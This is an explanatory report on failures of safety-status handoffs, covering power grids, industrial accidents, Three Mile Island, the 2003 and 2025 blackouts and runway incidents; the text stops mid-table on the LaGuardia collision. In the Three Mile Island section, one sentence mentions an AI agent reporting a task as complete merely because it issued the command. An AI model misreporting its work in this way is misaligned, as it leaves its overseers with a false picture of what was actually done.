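# How safety-relevant status information fails between organisations, and what this means for deployed AI systems

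## What a status handoff is and the ways it fails

A status is a statement about the present condition of something that safety depends on, such as that a power line is dead, a runway is clear or a road is closed. The people who act on a status have often not checked it themselves but heard it from someone else, who may well work for another organisation. A status handoff occurs when the party that knows a status passes it to a party that will act on it. Utilities, railways, hospitals and airports rely on these handoffs constantly. Companies that run AI systems rely on them too, as when driverless taxis encountered dark traffic lights during the San Francisco blackout of December 2025.

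In an invented example, a contractor's crew has come to replace the insulators on line 12, an overhead power line. At 09:10 a controller in the utility's control room, where staff monitor and operate the network remotely, opens the circuit breakers at both ends of the line. A utility technician tests the line for voltage and clamps it to the ground at each end, so that any current that reaches it by mistake will flow to earth. The technician then tells the controller, "Line 12 is dead and earthed," and the controller tells the crew. At 09:50 grass catches fire under the line. The fire service asks whether its people can go in with hoses, and the controller repeats the same sentence to them.

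The technician is the source, meaning the instrument, person or program that first produces a status. The crew and the fire service are receivers, the parties that act on the status, and the controller was also a receiver when the technician called. A field crew is a group of people working on or near the equipment. The contractor's people are a field crew, and so are the firefighters while they stand under the line. Each party also has a process model, a picture of the system's state that it uses to make decisions. The controller's process model covers breakers, clamps and neighbouring lines and changes with every call, while the fire commander's has a single entry about electricity.

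At 13:00, with half the insulators still to do, a fresh crew relieves the first one. The conversation between the two crews is a handover, which is a status handoff that also transfers responsibility for unfinished work. The 09:50 call was not a handover, because the fire service learned something about line 12 but took on no responsibility for it. At 14:30 the work is finished and the controller switches the line back on.

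### Seven failures on line 12

1. *Never produced.* The technician leaves for an urgent fault elsewhere, and nobody tests the line or fits the clamps. The crew can see that the breakers are open and starts work on a guess.
2. *Wrong at the source.* The technician tests and earths line 13, on the next row of towers, and reports line 12. Everyone after that repeats the error faithfully.
3. *Not sent.* One clamp is broken, so the technician earths only one end, notes this in the substation's log and tells nobody, much as nobody told the night shift on the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988 about a missing relief valve.
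4. *Sent late.* At 14:25 the controller warns the fire service's dispatchers that line 12 will go live in five minutes. They are busy with another fire and radio the warning on at 14:50.
5. *Sent to the wrong party.* The controller rings the number on the job sheet to warn the crew. It belongs to the morning foreman, who went home at 13:00.
6. *Misunderstood.* The towers carry line 12 on one side and line 14, which is live, on the other. The fire commander takes "line 12 is dead" to cover every wire overhead.
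7. *Not withdrawn when it ceased to be true.* The controller makes sure that the contractor's crew is clear and restores the power. The fire service is not on the job sheet and nobody calls it. Its commander is still acting on the answer from 09:50.

By 14:30 that answer is a stale status, meaning it was true when produced but has since become false. A common safeguard is the read-back, in which the receiver repeats a message so that the sender can check it. It would do little here, because the commander could repeat "line 12 is dead" word for word and still picture the wrong wires, and the technician would confirm a read-back that repeated the mistake about line 13.

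The harm a missing message does depends on how the receiver interprets silence. A crew that treats every line as live until told otherwise loses an hour when the message that a line is dead doesn't arrive. The same habit does not protect the firefighters at 14:30, because they have already been told the line is dead and now take silence to mean that nothing has changed.

### Turner and Leveson

A central theme of *Man-Made Disasters* (1978), by the British sociologist Barry Turner, is information that exists but does not reach the people who need it. The book drew on 84 accident reports that the British government had published over eleven years. Turner's earlier paper, *The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters* (1976), compared the public inquiries into three disasters and found common features including rigid institutional beliefs and neglected complaints from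 outsiders. According to *Organizational disasters* (Choo, 2008), Turner found that disasters develop over a long incubation period in which people miss or misread the warning signs.

Turner also asked why people do not use available information. In his cases, the information was buried in a mass of irrelevant material, it arrived only at the moment of crisis, the recipient treated it passively as an administrative matter, or the recipient could not put the pieces together. Only the second of these clearly matches one of the seven failures, a status sent late. The other three can happen after a correct message has reached the right party in good time, so a sound handoff may not be enough to ensure that the information is used.

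In one of Choo's cases, an organisation prevented a status from being established. In 2003, film of the space shuttle *Columbia*'s launch showed foam striking the craft but gave no clear view of the damage. Three requests for pictures of the shuttle in orbit followed, one from a manager at United Space Alliance, a contractor. The mission's managers cancelled all three because they did not think foam could do critical damage, they worried about the schedule, and the requests had not come through the proper channels. As a result, nobody established during the flight that the wing had a hole in it, and *Columbia* broke up on its return.

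The term "process model" comes from Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT who set out the accident model STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes) in 2004 and expanded it in the book *Engineering a Safer World* (2011). STAMP treats an accident as a loss of control, whereas older models describe a chain of broken parts and human slips. Its unit of analysis is a loop. A controller, which may be a person or a program, decides on an action, and an actuator carries it out, changing the physical process. Sensors measure the change and report it to the controller, which updates its process model and decides again. In STAMP, accidents can happen when the process model no longer matches the real state, because the controller then gives orders that would be safe only in the state it assumes. They can also happen when equipment fails to carry out a good order or when two controllers give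 conflicting orders.

On line 12, the utility's controller has a complete loop, with a switch to close the breaker and instruments that show the result. The fire commander is also a controller, because the commander decides where firefighters stand. But the commander has no instrument on the line and relies on another organisation to report its status by telephone. A status handoff is the part of one party's feedback that another party has to supply.

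An explosion at a chemical plant in Pascagoula, Mississippi, in October 2002 fits the scheme well. Staff thought that a distillation column, shut down five weeks earlier, was isolated and on standby, so they saw no need to act. According to the *Safety Digest* of the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), steam was leaking through manual valves and heating the 1,200 gallons of mononitrotoluene still inside. The chemical decomposed and the column exploded, injuring three workers, although nobody had given a reckless order.

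STAMP fits nearly every accident, which limits its value as evidence. People rarely mean to cause an accident, so an investigator who looks afterwards for a gap between belief and reality will usually find one. This makes STAMP a good way to organise an investigation, but it can't show how common such gaps are.

### Counting the failures

*Communication and Coordination Failures in the Process Industries* (Laberge, Bullemer and Whitlow, 2008) covers 14 incidents at refineries, chemical plants and similar sites, chosen from 40 incident reports, 32 public and 8 from companies' own files. The researchers drew up a timeline for each incident and counted as a failure any breakdown in communication or coordination that, if corrected, would have prevented the incident, made it less likely or reduced its consequences. They found 207 failures, a mean of 14.78 per incident with a standard deviation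 of 5.90. Four analysts then independently sorted the failures into ten types, agreeing 70% of the time on average and settling disagreements by discussion.

Only 61 of the 207 failures were failures of communication. Of these, 24 were between functional groups such as operations and maintenance, 14 within a shift team, 10 between people and their equipment (displays, labels, alarms), 7 between shift teams and 6 between companies. The other 146 were failures of coordination, 65 of them in planning. Five of the 146 involved people who had not sought out the status of the plant when they came on duty or began a task. These also belong with status handoffs, and adding them to the 61 gives 66, or about a third of the total.

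The figure of six between companies should not reassure anyone worried about organisational boundaries. The definitions place maintenance crews among a site's functional groups and do not separate contractors from employees, so a message lost between a plant and its contractor could easily be counted in another row. The paper also relies only on written reports, and it warns that the investigators behind them had biases of their own.

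The number of communication flaws a study finds depends at least as much on its counting rules as on the industry. Karanikas and Passenier, in *The AVAC-COM Communication Model and Taxonomy*, applied a different scheme to 103 aviation investigation reports from five countries and found 256 communication flaws, about 2.5 per report. The process-industry figure is about six times as high, but it drops from 14.78 to about 4.4 without the coordination failures, and the remaining difference may come from how finely each team divided its events. The figures therefore don't show that refineries communicate six times worse than airlines. The line 12 list also depends on coding choices. One analyst might code the technician's note about the broken clamp as "not sent", and another as "sent to the wrong party" because it went into a logbook.

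### What counts from accidents can show

Laberge and colleagues chose their 14 incidents from those whose reports described a communication or coordination failure, or for which the team could hypothesise one. In the ranking that followed, according to the slides for their conference talk, they gave an incident 9 points if the failure had caused it and 1 point if the failure had merely been latent. Their sample can show which kinds of failure occur together, but not what share of incidents involve them, because the team selected only incidents with a known or hypothesised failure.

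Hindsight adds to the problem. A follow-up study, *Common Operations Failure Modes in the Process Industries* (Bullemer and Laberge, 2011), coded 32 incidents and found 539 failures of operating practice in general. One of the incidents was the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 people and which three separate inquiries had already examined. Bullemer and Laberge identified failures of real-time team communication there that appear in none of the three inquiry reports. They may have seen something the inquiries missed, or knowing the outcome may have made it easy to find one more thing that somebody should have said, and the count of failures can't show which.

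The deepest gap is the missing comparison. Let p be the share of accidents that came after a failed handoff, and let q be the share of all working shifts, quiet ones included, that contain a failed handoff. The risk of an accident on a shift with a failed handoff, divided by the risk on a shift without one, is then

[p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − q) / q]

Suppose that p is one half. If handoffs fail on 5% of all shifts (q = 0.05), the risk is 19 times as high on those shifts as on the others. If they fail on half of all shifts, the risk is the same with or without a failure. Accident reports give at best an estimate of p. They contain no information about q, however many are collected. Karanikas and Passenier cite a 1981 study that found problems of information transfer in over 70% of 28,000 reports by pilots and air traffic controllers, but all of those reports were filed because something had gone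 wrong, so they cannot be used to estimate q.

A refinery experiment in Durban, South Africa, gives some idea of q. In *Effective Shift Handover*, Plocher, Yin and colleagues had ten pairs of operators deal with breakdowns on a plant simulator, with one operator handing over to the other halfway through. The operators had a median of about 20 years in operations. With the refinery's ordinary logbook, outgoing operators wrote down 57% of the items that experts expected to see, and incoming operators recalled 42% of the key items straight afterwards. With a logbook built around a checklist, the figures rose to 76% and 51%, though the gain in recall could be chance (p = 0.12) and every pair used the checklist second, after practising once. The scripted breakdowns also gave operators more to report than a quiet night would. Even so, if "failed" means that one relevant item got lost, then q is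 probably close to 1 and an investigator will find a failed handover before almost any accident. A study can show something about risk only if it uses a stricter definition of failure and applies it to ordinary shifts too.

### "Every second accident"

The trade press widely repeats one statistic about shift handover. EHS Today's *Why Poor Shift Handover Can Lead to Serious Oil & Gas Incidents* (2019) attributes "every second incident or accident in the process industry" to communication errors at shift handover, but gives no source. Later that month, Chemical Processing's *Poor Shift Handover Invites Danger* (2019) repeated the claim, citing EHS Today and adding the word "reportedly". Yokogawa's *Shift-Handover*, an undated blog post from a company that sells shift-handover software, contains nearly the same sentence, also without a source.

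EHS Today and Yokogawa both put the claim right after another figure, one oil company's finding that startup, shutdown and changeover periods took up less than 5% of staff time but accounted for 40% of plant incidents. Yokogawa credits that figure to a 2009 safety conference of the NPRA, an American refiners' association. The contents list of the NPRA's *National Safety Conference and Exhibition 2009* (2009) has nineteen titles. None is about shift handover, and the closest is about 12-hour shift rotas, though the figure could be in any of the papers. Energy Magazine credits the figure to the association under its present name, AFPM, but broadens the finding by changing one company's plant incidents to "industrial accidents" and "changeover" to "shift handover".

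The "every second" claim may come from a 2010 refining study, cited in the CSB's digest, which found that 50% of process safety incidents occurred during startups, shutdowns and other infrequent events. Somebody could have produced the claim by shortening "startup, shutdown and changeover" to "handover". This is conjecture, and a startup is different from a change of shift.

The process-industry counts do not support the claim either. Laberge and colleagues found seven failures between shift teams, a category that includes handover, in fourteen incidents. At most half of the incidents therefore involved such a failure, and all fourteen were chosen because communication or coordination had failed in them. In the larger follow-up, shift handover is not among the ten most common failure modes. None of the published versions of the claim traces back to a study that counted accidents with handover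 errors and found that they made up half.

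## Status that is wrong before anyone passes it on

The false status in the line 12 example came from a human slip, when the technician earthed the wrong line. Instruments and programs can also produce false statuses. An indicator can show the command given rather than its result. A display can stop updating and still look normal, and a program can calculate a status from incomplete data.

### The valve light at Three Mile Island

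At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, lost the water supply that normally carried its heat away. Pressure rose, a relief valve opened, and the reactor shut down automatically. The valve should have closed when the pressure fell, but it stuck open and let cooling water escape. According to BTW Media's *Three Mile Island control room instrumentation accountability*, two hours and twenty-two minutes passed before operators closed a second valve downstream and stopped the leak.

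The operators at Three Mile Island believed the relief valve was shut because of its indicator light. The President's Commission that investigated the accident found that the light showed only that the signal to close had been sent. The plant had added the light after the valve stuck open a year earlier. A light wired to the command is correct whenever the valve works, so it can seem reliable for a long time and then be wrong when the valve sticks, which is the fault it was meant to reveal.

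Other instruments showed signs of the leak. The drain pipe was too hot, coolant pressure was falling, and both the water in the containment sump and the radiation level were rising. But someone had to put these signs together to infer the leak, while the light seemed to show directly whether the valve was closed. The Institution of Chemical Engineers' *Three Mile Island Incident Summary* lists the lack of a position indicator among the root causes and calls the "command to close" signal an inadequate proxy.

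The remedy is to measure the result, as the technician does by testing line 12 for voltage. Open breakers mean the line should be dead, and the test shows whether it is. Software can also report a command as if it were the result, as the indicator at Three Mile Island did. For example, an AI agent may report a task as complete because it has issued the command.

### Frozen alarms in Ohio

Shortly after 4 p.m. on 14 August 2003, a power failure that began in northern Ohio spread across parts of eight US states and Ontario. About 50 million people lived in the affected area, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's interim report, *Causes of the August 14th Blackout in the United States and Canada* (2003). The Task Force's final report, *August 14th Blackout* (2004), reconstructs the afternoon from computer logs, interviews and recorded telephone calls.

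FirstEnergy ran the network around Cleveland and Akron, and American Electric Power (AEP) ran a neighbouring one. Each utility had a reliability coordinator, an organisation that monitors the grid across a region and warns the utilities in it. FirstEnergy's was MISO and AEP's was PJM.

Nobody can watch every reading on a network that size, so control-room software raises an alarm when a breaker opens or a reading passes a limit. FirstEnergy's last valid alarm came at 14:14. The alarm program then stalled while processing an event, and new data accumulated until its buffers overflowed. Nothing warned the controllers, because FirstEnergy had no alarm for a failure of the alarm system. The rest of the software kept collecting valid readings and sending them to MISO and AEP. The controllers could have looked for changes by paging through the screens by hand, but they didn't know that the alarms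 had failed.

At 14:41 the server that ran the alarm program failed, and a backup took over automatically. The alarm program was still stalled after the transfer, and the backup failed thirteen minutes later. Screens that normally refreshed every one to three seconds took up to 59 seconds. The pens on the control room's paper charts kept drawing the last valid reading as a straight line, which looks much like a steady network. The Task Force found no indication that any controller noticed or reported the charts, although two people talk about "flatlining" in a recording from 15:01.

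The server failures automatically paged FirstEnergy's computer staff, who restarted the main server at 15:08. Its diagnostics showed every process running, so they believed they had fixed the problem, but the alarms were still frozen. The staff did not ask the control room whether alarms were arriving, and the control room did not tell them that alarms were missing until 15:42. For almost an hour and a half, the controllers, like the firefighters on line 12, took silence as a sign that nothing had changed.

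### How a state estimator works

Some statuses are calculated. A utility's estimate of when power will return, for example, can be badly inaccurate when the data behind it are incomplete. Grid coordinators depend on a more elaborate calculation called state estimation.

A coordinator has meters on only part of the network, and each meter is slightly off. A state estimator is a program that fits the readings to a mathematical model of the network, which includes a list of the lines in service. There are more readings than unknowns, so the program looks for the set of voltages that best fits all the readings, and small meter errors largely cancel out. Controllers then use the result for contingency analysis, in which a program simulates losing each line and power plant in turn to check whether the rest would be overloaded.

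An invented network shows the effect of one wrong line status. Three identical lines join a power station, A, and two towns, B and C, in a triangle. Town B draws 90 megawatts (MW) and town C draws 180 MW. With every line in service, 120 MW flows from A to B, 150 MW from A to C and 30 MW from B to C. Then line B–C trips, so A–B carries 90 MW and A–C carries 180 MW. Every meter is correct, but the model still lists B–C as in service.

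In a triangle of identical lines, the flow from B to C must equal the flow on A–C minus the flow on A–B. That difference would now be 90 MW, but the B–C meter reads zero, so no set of voltages can match all the readings. If every meter is weighted equally, the closest fit is 120 MW on A–B, 150 MW on A–C and 30 MW on B–C. These are exactly the flows from before the trip, and each is now wrong by 30 MW. A real estimator would either flag such a result as having a large error or fail to reach a solution. In both cases, the contingency analysis would have no sound basis.

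In symbols, the readings are z = Hx + e, where x is the unknown state of the network, H describes how the lines connect, and e is the meters' error. A wrong line status means that the true H differs from the one in the model by some matrix D. According to *False Analog Data Injection Attack Towards Topology Errors* (2018), the mistake is detectable if

(I − M)Dx ≠ 0

where I is the identity matrix and M is the matrix that turns readings into fitted values. The mistake has to leave a mismatch that no adjustment of the voltages can absorb. If towns B and C drew equal amounts, line B–C would carry no power, Dx would be zero, and the loss of the line would leave no trace in any meter.

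In larger networks, the mismatch can help locate the error. In the simulations in *Modelling Power Network* (2017), mismatches were much larger at the two ends of the branch with the wrong status than elsewhere, and they fell to the level of ordinary noise after the status was corrected. Some newer methods model every switch separately. *A Convex Method of Generalized State Estimation using Circuit-theoretic Node-breaker Model* (2021) tests one of these methods on eight simulated substations, using data that included two false switch positions and a false load reading.

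*Exploiting sparse structures and synergy designs to advance situational awareness* (2024) describes a case that even these methods can't resolve. Suppose a line has two switches in a row and one of them is open. No current flows whatever the position of the other, so the meters can't show which of the two is open, and the program may pick the wrong one. This error doesn't affect the calculated flows, but it could matter a great deal to a field crew working on the section of line between the switches.

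### MISO loses its estimate

MISO's state estimator first produced a poor fit at about 12:15. A line owned by another utility, Cinergy, was out of service, but nobody had yet set up an automatic link to send its status to the estimator. An analyst corrected the status by hand and had a good solution by 13:00. While looking for the problem, the analyst had switched off the timer that ran the estimator every five minutes, and went to lunch without switching it back on.

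Staff discovered this at about 14:40 and restarted the timer, but the program failed again. At 14:02 a tree had put the Stuart–Atlanta line in southern Ohio out of service. The line belonged to Dayton Power & Light and lay in PJM's territory. MISO checked the industry's shared outage database, but Dayton had not posted the outage. No rule set a deadline for posting outages, and some companies updated the database only once a day.

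At 15:09 a MISO engineer identified the Stuart–Atlanta line as the likely problem, but a MISO operator mistakenly replied that it was in service. The engineer spent another twenty minutes trying to make the model fit with the line included. MISO then phoned PJM, learned that the line was out of service and corrected the model. The contingency analysis worked again at 15:41, and both tools were back in automatic operation at 16:04, about two minutes before the blackout began to spread. The Task Force's simulations show that losing Stuart–Atlanta had no significant electrical effect on FirstEnergy's network. The outage mattered only because the line's false status disabled the tool that could have warned MISO about other lines.

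### What each control room believed

By mid-afternoon FirstEnergy's alarms were down and MISO had no working estimate of the grid's state. Three major FirstEnergy lines then failed within 36 minutes, each after touching an overgrown tree.

| Time | What was true | What FirstEnergy's controllers believed | What the others believed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:27 | Star–South Canton, a line shared with AEP, tripped and reconnected | Nothing had happened | AEP saw the trip at its own end and telephoned at 14:32 |
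| 15:05 | Harding–Chamberlin tripped at 44% of its rating | The line was in service | MISO received the breaker signals, but its software did not link them to a line; MISO found out that evening |
| 15:19 | The 14:27 trip was real | No alarm meant no problem | AEP had confirmation from its equipment, but a minute later decided to treat some of the evidence as a "fluke" |
| 15:32 | Hanna–Juniper tripped, pushing Star–South Canton to 120% of its normal rating | The line was in service | AEP asked PJM to arrange relief for Star–South Canton; MISO warned FirstEnergy what would follow *if* Hanna–Juniper failed |
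| 15:41 | Star–South Canton tripped for good | Something was wrong, probably on somebody else's network | AEP and PJM were still discussing how to relieve the line |
| 15:56 | Sammis–Star, the last major route from the south, was overloaded | AEP "must have lost some major stuff" | PJM believed that Sammis–Star was past its emergency limit and told FirstEnergy so |

At 16:05:57 Sammis–Star tripped, and the blackout spread beyond Ohio within minutes.

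By the end of the 15:19 call, AEP had twice given FirstEnergy a true status from its own instruments. FirstEnergy's only evidence against it was the absence of an alarm. Yet AEP came away doubting its own equipment, and FirstEnergy did not check the breakers.

Other callers reported parts of the problem. The operator of the Perry nuclear plant called three times between 15:35 and 15:46 about voltage swings, the last time to say that the plant was close to shutting down. At 15:45 a tree-trimming crew reported seeing a tree short-circuit a line, but they named Eastlake–Juniper instead of Hanna–Juniper. The controller could see current flowing on Eastlake–Juniper, so the report added to the confusion. FirstEnergy's controllers also rarely shared what callers told them. They kept separate handwritten logs, and one of them worked across the hall from the others.

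The Task Force estimated that switching off 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron before the Sammis–Star line tripped could have averted the wider blackout, but that by 15:46 it may already have been too late. That left operators about 40 minutes to act after the Harding–Chamberlin line was lost, longer than the 30 minutes grid policy allowed for making a network secure again. But FirstEnergy could switch off few customers remotely, and its controllers had no simulator training for emergencies. Correct statuses would have given them a chance to prevent the wider blackout, but success would have been far from certain.

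### Defences and the rules that followed

A time stamp lets a receiver see how old a reading is only if it records when the reading was taken. On FirstEnergy's charts, for example, the paper kept moving, so each old reading appeared beside a new time. The Task Force recommended stamping data at the point of observation with a clock signal from GPS satellites, mainly because its investigators had struggled to put thousands of unsynchronised records in order.

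A quality flag is attached to a reading and shows whether the reading is good, old, suspect or entered by hand. It works for faults that the source or the software can detect. MISO, however, had received no reading for the Stuart–Atlanta line, and its model kept the line in service. A flag would have helped there only if the software could also mark a line's status as "unknown".

An independent second source can catch errors that flags miss. AEP's instruments at the far end of the Star–South Canton line were such a source, and their readings were correct. But FirstEnergy had no rule for what to do when two sources disagreed, such as requiring controllers to treat a line as tripped until somebody had checked the breakers.

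An alarm system needs its own failure warning. One common design is the heartbeat monitor, in which a program sends a signal at fixed intervals and a separate device alerts the controllers when the signal stops. FirstEnergy's diagnostics at 15:08 showed that the alarm program was running, so a heartbeat that confirmed only this would also have missed the failure. A better check sends a test event through the whole system and confirms that it triggers an alarm.

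Two of these defences, data-quality checks and alarms on the alarm system, eventually became binding in North America. In 2003, the operating policies of NERC, the industry's reliability body, were not legally enforceable. NERC's draft *TOP-010-1* (2015) called on each transmission operator to have a procedure, including criteria, for assessing the quality of its real-time data. The federal energy regulator approved the standard in 2016, thirteen years after the blackout. A later version, *TOP-010-1(i)*, also covers the 14:14 failure by requiring a monitor that notifies controllers when the alarm processor fails. NERC's *Technical Rationale for Reliability Standard TOP-010-1(i)* (2020) gives heartbeat monitors as an example. NERC's *Proposed Reliability Standards IRO-018-1 and TOP-010-1* sets out a parallel standard that applies the data-quality duty to reliability coordinators such as MISO.

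The data-quality rule requires companies to choose their own criteria, so it sets no common limit on how old or doubtful a reading may be. These standards also do not require an independent second source for a line's status. A separate rule for coordinators, in a 2017 NERC text, calls for monitoring systems that run on redundant infrastructure. This protects against broken hardware, but FirstEnergy had a backup server, and the program was still stalled when that server took over.

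### The Iberian blackout of 2025

On 28 April 2025 mainland Spain and Portugal lost power completely. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, traces the collapse to voltage that rose too high and made generators disconnect one after another. Its diagram of causes includes no failed alarm system or state estimator, so the blackout did not repeat the failures in Ohio.

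In the 2025 Iberian blackout, as at Three Mile Island, operators knew what had been commanded but could not see the result. Grid operators control voltage partly through reactive power, the portion of the electrical flow that supports voltage but does no useful work. Spain's operator set the amount that power stations should supply or absorb. But according to pv magazine's *Entso-E report finds systemic failures behind 2025 Iberian blackout* (2026), operators had no real-time view of the gap between the reactive power the system required and what generators delivered. Some conventional power stations were falling short.

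Other data did not exist or did not reach the people who needed them. Local network companies had no actual output figures for generators under 1 MW, mostly rooftop solar panels, as pv magazine also reports. Several plant owners had no fault records, so the investigators could not establish why some generators had disconnected. Much of this belongs under "never produced" on the line 12 list, whereas FirstEnergy's computers held the right readings all afternoon.

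A live comparison of required and delivered reactive power could have shown earlier which power stations were not providing what the operator was counting on. By the final moments, better monitoring could not have rescued the grid. In ENTSO-E's timeline, the first large loss of generation came at 12:32:57, and the peninsula fell out of step with the rest of Europe 22 seconds later. Spanish controllers still had equipment in reserve that would have lowered the voltage, but they had to connect it manually and ran out of time.

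## Spoken messages between control rooms and people in the field

During the 2003 blackout, control rooms in Ohio learned much of what they knew about each other's lines by telephone. Speech is still a common way to get an urgent message to a cockpit, a truck or a field crew, and the usual protection is the read-back, in which the recipient repeats the message. Aviation shows most clearly how this works and fails, because airports record their radio traffic and investigators look into incidents even when nobody was hurt.

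### One instruction from start to finish

Suppose a utility's controller wants a technician at a substation to open switch 12A, which disconnects line 12. The controller first decides who needs to hear the instruction and how to word it. Communication can fail at this stage if the wording has two meanings, or if the controller wrongly decides that nobody needs to be told. Standard phrases with one agreed meaning help prevent ambiguity, and starting with the receiver's name makes clear whom the message is for. Snohomish PUD's *Communications*, a set of rules from a utility in Washington State, also requires the controller to speak directly to the person who will operate the switch, and both people to identify themselves.

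The message then has to travel over a telephone line or a radio channel. A shared radio channel carries one voice at a time. If two people press the transmit button together, listeners may hear one of them, a fragment or noise, and the speakers may not notice. Hills and buildings can also block the signal. *Safety-critical communication*, guidance from a Western Australian regulator, the Department of Mines and Petroleum, classes poor radio coverage among "system failures", separately from bad wording and bad listening.

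The technician in the field has to hear the message, realise who it is for and take in every part of it. The technician then reads it back: "Open switch 12A." The controller checks this against the intended instruction and confirms it or gives the instruction again. The technician acts only after the controller confirms the read-back. The technician could still operate the wrong switch, so the controller also needs a report that 12A is open, ideally from an instrument that measures the switch's position.

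Grid operators call the sequence of instruction, repetition and confirmation "three-part communication". NERC's *COM-002-4* (2017) makes it compulsory for spoken one-to-one operating instructions on the North American grid. The receiver must either repeat the instruction, not necessarily word for word, and get confirmation, or ask to hear it again. The sender must confirm a correct repetition and reissue the instruction after an incorrect one. If the receiver does not respond or has not understood, the sender must take an "alternative action".

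The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approved the standard in 2015, twelve years after the blackout. Its approval order, *Communications Reliability Standards*, says that companies must also train staff in the protocols and assess every year whether staff follow them. The same protocols apply in routine operations and in emergencies. Only the approach to enforcement differs, according to NERC's *COM-002-4 Operating Personnel Communications Protocols Rationale and Technical Justification*. Using the same protocols seems wise, since a controller under pressure is unlikely to remember a procedure used only in emergencies.

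The standard has a gap for status handoffs. NERC defines an operating instruction as a command to change or preserve the state of equipment, which excludes general information. "Open switch 12A" is therefore an operating instruction, but "Line 12 is dead", which the fire commander relied on, is not. The standard also does not bind fire services. AEP's call to FirstEnergy at 15:19 on the day of the blackout, about a line that had tripped and reconnected, would probably have fallen outside the standard too.

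### "Expect backtrack" at Goa

Dabolim airport in Goa has two sets of controllers. The Airports Authority of India directs airliners on the taxiways, and the Indian Navy, whose base it is, controls the runway on a different radio frequency. On the morning of 3 April 2026, an Air India Express airliner with 171 people aboard taxied onto the runway while a navy fighter was taking off.

The Free Press Journal's *Goa Airport Near-Miss* describes the exchange, drawing on the final report of India's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau. The ground controller first told the crew to prepare for runway 26, then changed it to runway 08 and added "expect a backtrack", meaning that they would probably have to taxi along the runway to reach the starting point for take-off. The captain mistook this forecast for permission.

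The ground controller then told the crew to taxi via taxiway N2 and "hold at holding point Runway 08". The crew read back "Taxi via N2 Runway 08", omitting "hold at holding point", the only words that kept the aircraft off the runway. The controller did not notice. The Free Press Journal attributes the read-back to the co-pilot, a trainee, but a passage of the report quoted in ETV Bharat's *AI Express Flight Crew's Lapse Probably Led To Runway Incursion* (2026) attributes the error to the captain.

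Another message from the crew could have exposed the mistake. They announced "entering runway", which was true, but they told the ground controller, who assumed that they had already changed frequency and had the navy's clearance. The navy tower did not know about the airliner and had cleared the fighter for take-off. Business Today's *Air India Express crew lapses led to Goa runway incursion* reports that the fighter lifted off about 2,000 metres along the runway, with the airliner some 900 to 1,000 metres further on.

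The bureau wants Indian controllers to reconsider the phrase "expect backtrack" and to insist on complete read-backs. According to The New Indian Express' *AAIB flags gaps in DGCA-Defence coordination, seeks formal info-sharing after runway incursion*, the navy and the airports authority have also agreed that the ground controller will call the navy tower at the start of each day to confirm the runway in use and the frequency for the changeover. That call can't cover a runway change made later in the day, when an airliner is about to taxi. The bureau may also know less about the navy's side of the incident than about the cockpit, because its requests for naval data went through headquarters and some evidence was gone by the time they were answered.

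### A correction cut off at Changi

A controller who catches a wrong read-back still has to get the correction through. On 19 May 2025, a controller at Singapore's Changi Airport cleared a Malaysia Airlines jet to line up on the runway. The pilots then realised the cabin was not ready and asked for two more minutes. AsiaOne (2026) describes what followed, drawing on the final report of Singapore's Transport Safety Investigation Bureau.

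The controller said, "Line-up clearance cancelled and report when ready." The crew read back "cleared line-up and wait", which meant the opposite. The controller noticed and told them to stop at the holding point. Someone else was probably transmitting at the same moment, and the pilots heard only the words about the holding point. They again read back a wrong instruction. This time the controller did not correct them at once, and the jet rolled onto the runway. The airport's surface-monitoring system alerted the controller, and nobody was hurt.

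The captain told investigators that he had understood the controller's phrase but was more used to a direct command, such as "cancel line-up clearance". In July 2025, two months after the incident, Singapore's aviation authority published a handbook with a different wording: "Hold position. Line-up clearance cancelled." The authority saw no need to turn the second sentence into a command, because "hold position" is already a command.

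The authority has a good point about word order. A pilot who hears only the first two words of the new phrase will still stop, while one who hears only "line-up clearance" may well enter the runway. But interference can cut off the beginning of a message as easily as the end, so the controller would still have to act on every wrong read-back.

### How often read-backs go wrong

Incident reports can't give a rate of read-back errors, and accident reports can't show how often handoffs fail, because both leave out routine operations. In *An Analysis of En Route Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* (1993), Kim Cardosi analysed 48 hours of recorded routine traffic from eight US centres that control aircraft between airports. Fewer than 1% of the controllers' messages led to a communication error, and errors were more common when a message contained more items.

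The share of wrong read-backs that controllers miss is harder to measure. William Monan's study for NASA, *The Hearback Problem* (1988), examined voluntary reports of such misses. Such reports can show how an error gets past a controller, for instance when the controller is already talking to the next aircraft, but they can't be used to estimate the share missed. Few people report an error that the controller corrected, and nobody reports one that no one noticed.

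Both numbers matter. If controllers give N instructions, crews read back a share r of them wrongly, and controllers miss a share m of those, the number of uncorrected errors is

N × r × m

Suppose a busy airport's controllers give 2,000 instructions a day, crews read back 0.5% of them incorrectly, and controllers miss one in five of those errors. These figures are invented, but the 0.5% is within Cardosi's limit. Two errors a day would then go uncorrected. Most would be harmless, such as a wrong radio frequency that the pilot soon discovers.

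*Communications Problems in Marine Casualties* (McCallum, Raby and colleagues, 2000) found that the most common communication failure at sea was not sending a needed message, whereas the failures above involve messages that were sent. Over seven months, 29 US Coast Guard investigators used a special questionnaire on 589 marine casualties (accidents to ships and the people on them). They screened the serious cases for signs of a communication problem, examined 50 closely and confirmed a problem in 38. In 68% of those 38, someone had failed to start a needed communication.

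Sometimes nobody had recognised the danger. But in almost half of the cases where nobody spoke up, one crew member had seen the threat and kept quiet, usually because they thought somebody else knew. A read-back could not have helped in any of these cases, because there was no message to repeat.

### "Stop" at LaGuardia

On the night of 22 March 2026, an Air Canada Express jet landing at New York's LaGuardia Airport hit a fire truck that a controller had cleared to cross the runway. Both pilots died. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has not yet determined a cause. Its *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* (2026) reconstructs the last seconds before the collision from radio recordings, tracking data and video.

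The truck, call sign Truck 1, was leading seven vehicles to an emergency involving another aircraft. Another vehicle in the convoy had called the tower a minute and a half earlier, but a simultaneous transmission had obscured the call. One of the two controllers on duty was coordinating the emergency, so the other was giving instructions on both the runway and taxiway frequencies.

| Time | On the radio | Truck 1 | The jet |
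|---|---|---|---|
| 23:37:04 | The controller clears Truck 1 and its convoy to cross | Waiting on the taxiway | About 130 feet up, 4,400 feet from the crossing |
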